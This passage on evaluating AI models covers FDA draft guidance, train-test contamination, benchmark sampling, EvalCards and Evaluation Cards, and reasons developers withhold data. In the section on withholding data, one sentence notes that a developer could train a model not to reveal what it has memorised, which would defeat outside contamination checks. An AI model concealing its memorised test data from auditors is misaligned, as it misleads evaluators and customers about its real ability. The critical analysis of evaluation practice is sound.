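These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has marked the document "Draft – Not for Implementation". According to the certification organisation NSF, the guidance was only on the FDA's second-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, but that the FDA had just made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months.

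Rules for devices based on generative AI, such as language models, are at an even earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its priorities for the coming year also include draft guidance on the subject.

### Research papers and familiar data

AI researchers have long tested models narrowly. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 language and computer vision papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the training distribution and 53 used data from a different one; some used both. So 142 papers (73%) had no test outside the training distribution. In medical imaging, only four of 25 papers had such a test. Only 26 of the 195 papers gave error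 bars or any other measure of variation.

Testing on familiar data isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers often want to know which of two learning algorithms is better, and an internal test is a fair way to compare them. Hutchinson and colleagues call this a learner-centric evaluation. An application-centric evaluation asks how a model will behave in a particular setting, along with the people and equipment there. Problems arise when somebody uses results from the first kind to make a decision that needs the second, because this relies on an assumption that they call test data validity:

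accuracy in use ≈ accuracy on the test data

The company with the X-ray model made the same assumption when it advertised 98% accuracy to all hospitals.

Readers of those older papers could at least tell what kind of test each one used, because benchmark designers usually specified both the training and test data.

### Overlap between training and test data

Readers of a language model's evaluation report usually can't tell how many of the test questions were in the model's training data. Developers choose that data, much of it from the web, and often keep it private. Other people write the tests and often publish them, so the questions can end up in the training data.

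Test questions can get into the training data in several ways. A developer may collect a published test along with the rest of the web, or the Wikipedia articles used to write a test. A company can also store the questions that evaluators send to its model and use them to train its next model.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked what developers of 30 leading models had disclosed about the overlap between training and test data, using results from before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published meaningful overlap figures and explained how it got them. Nine models passed, four because their training data was open, so anyone could measure the overlap, and five because their developers had published an analysis. Of the other 21, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google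 gave too little detail about its method, and the rest had no published analysis.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and correctly answers every question it has memorised. If m is the share of questions it has memorised, then

accuracy on the other questions = (0.80 − m) / (1 − m)

| Share of questions memorised | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |

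All four rows fit the same published score. Most of a customer's questions will be new, so the customer needs the figure in the second column, but can't calculate it without the figure in the first.

Overlap also makes it hard for a reader to tell which subjects a test covered. If a benchmark includes law, medicine and engineering but the model has memorised the law questions, its score on them is no evidence that it can answer new ones. The benchmark then effectively tests fewer subjects than it lists.

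Zhang and colleagues give an example from Codeforces, a programming competition website. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination. Somebody then found that the model solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but a fall from 100% to 0% is difficult to explain without memorisation.

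GPT-4 is also one of the nine models that passed, because OpenAI had published an overlap analysis. The count therefore includes any developer that disclosed something, however well or badly it measured the overlap. The researchers deliberately didn't grade the methods, which they describe as inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete.

Even an accurate overlap figure of zero would not show that a test was outside the training distribution. CLIP did well on sketches without close matches in its training data because it had trained on millions of other drawings. A language model could do well on new bar exam questions after training on thousands of old ones. That result would be useful to someone who wants help with bar exams, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the model would handle an unusual contract dispute.

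After the researchers contacted the developers, their 2025 paper included new information about three more models, bringing the total to 12 of 30. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the count no longer reflects what customers can buy in 2026. A much larger audit in 2026 found that evaluation reporting in general was still very incomplete, but its main results don't include an updated count of overlap reports.

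### How benchmarks choose their questions

Even with no overlap, a score supports a broad claim only if the questions represent the subject well. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the designers of 445 language-model benchmarks chose their questions. They searched more than 46,000 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the ones that introduced a suitable benchmark.

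In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from a convenience sample, meaning a dataset that was easy to get. Another 27.0% used convenience samples for some of their questions. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, in which designers define the whole range of possible tasks and pick from it at random. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it.

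AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, is an example of a convenience sample. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve competition problems, but it doesn't show how the model would do with the awkward numbers in an engineer's calculations. Adding more AIME problems wouldn't change that.

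The margin of error applies to the whole range of tasks if the sample is random, but with a convenience sample it applies at best to more questions from the same source. Suppose an insurance company tests a model on 500 questions from a licensing exam, and it gets 90% right, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If only 30% of customers' questions resemble those in the exam, the model's accuracy on all customers' questions could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, depending on how it does on the other 70%. The company could truthfully say that the model is about 90% accurate on licensing exam questions, but it would need to sample customers' questions to make the same claim about them.

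Convenience samples are still useful because they require little effort to collect, and an exam that people already take lets evaluators compare a model with human candidates. They can also be adequate for a narrow claim. For example, a company that sells a tool for practising AIME problems should test it on AIME problems.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model gets 82% of 500 questions right and another gets 80% of a different 500, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees only the two scores might mistake the gap for real progress.

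Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query in response to a request. More than 40% included artificial tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in invented conversations. A benchmark can test a narrow skill well and still cover very little of the work a customer wants done.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two recent proposals with similar names would make test results easier to interpret. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short form for developers to fill in. They argue that the original model card format doesn't require developers to link each ability they tested to a benchmark, a scoring rule and a prompting method.

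An EvalCard would state which types of input and output the developer tested. If a model accepts both text and images, a reader could see whether a score came from text alone. The developer would also list the languages it had tested, not just those it claims to support. For each ability, the card would give the benchmark, the score, the scoring rule and the prompting method. Other fields would cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders.

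The researchers filled in sample cards from information that developers had already published. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists English as the only tested language, which clearly limits what the results can support. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages but doesn't break down scores by language. It also has no scoring rule for six of its 11 benchmarks and no safety results.

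In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) worry that asking developers to complete another form would duplicate work, and that few would do it. Their software instead collects published results and organises them automatically. It labels every score with the family of benchmarks, the particular benchmark, the part of it that the evaluator used, and the scoring rule. If a company reports 99% "on MATH", for example, a reader could see whether this covers the whole benchmark or only one part, such as algebra.

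By the time of the paper, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items the researchers looked for. In 98.2% of cases, only one organisation had reported a given model's results on a given benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

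These figures measure how well evaluators document their tests, not how broad the tests are. Leaving out the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, makes a result harder to reproduce but doesn't indicate which languages the test covered. The 10.7% also depends on which items the researchers chose to list and how well software can find them.

The table compares the two proposals with the draft guidance for medical devices:

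| | FDA draft | Dhar and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the test | Sites, patients and equipment | Types of input and output, languages, benchmarks | Benchmark, part of the benchmark and scoring rule |
| Separation of training and test data | Company explains how it kept them apart | No separate field | Contamination is in the framework |
| Who supplies the information | Manufacturer | Developer | Software, from published sources |

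The Evaluation Cards software mostly gathers what developers have already published, so it can show that information is missing but usually can't supply it. The broader framework behind it includes questions about contamination and data held back for testing, but the software implements only part of that framework. EvalCards would give a buyer more direct answers about languages and types of input, if developers agree to fill them in.

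Neither proposal asks developers to compare the test data with the inputs customers will give the model. The FDA's draft does ask manufacturers to explain how their data represent the intended patients. That is easier for a device with one purpose than for a language model with millions of users, but a company that advertises its model for a particular job, such as answering insurance questions, could do the same for that job.

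### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, including commercial secrecy. According to Loganathan and colleagues, many device manufacturers withhold details of their algorithms as intellectual property. A full list of a language model's training sources could also help competitors build a similar product.

This is a much better argument for hiding an algorithm or a training set than for hiding the scope of a test. A competitor would gain little from learning that a company tested its detector on 400 scans from three hospitals, half of them from patients over 65. Zhang and colleagues don't insist that developers release their training data. A developer could keep the data private, measure its overlap with each benchmark it reports by whatever method it prefers, and publish the results. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the expectation that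 statisticians publish confidence intervals with their results.

Readers would then have to trust the developer's measurement, and the example of GPT-4 shows that this can go wrong. Outsiders can run some checks without the training data. For example, they can give a model the name of a benchmark and the beginning of a question, and see whether it completes the question word for word. They can also check whether the model has memorised the order of the questions. But a developer could train its model not to reveal what it has memorised, and these methods may miss questions that appeared only a few times in the training data. Regulators can also require a company to keep records of the steps it took to prevent overlap, as the FTC did with Workado.

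Privacy is another legitimate reason to withhold data, particularly in medicine. Patients' scans and records are confidential, and patients can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. But a summary table with the number of patients by age group, sex and scanner type would rarely identify anyone, and a company could merge very small groups, such as the only two patients with a rare disease at one hospital, into larger ones. Merging would lose some detail about those patients, but readers would still learn a lot about the rest.

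The third reason is test security. If an evaluator publishes its questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test less useful. Keeping the test private avoids much of this, but outsiders then have to rely on one organisation's judgement that the questions are good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing the questions with a trusted third party would help.

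Some evaluators write new questions after a model's training data ends. This works well at first, but the next model may have trained on those questions, and replacing them regularly is expensive and makes scores harder to compare over time. Others add a unique string of characters to their test files so that developers can filter them out. This works only if everyone uses the string, and it doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

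An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish how it chose them, how many there are for each subject and language, and a few examples it no longer uses. This would let a hospital or an insurance company see whether the test covered work like its own, without helping a developer train on the test.
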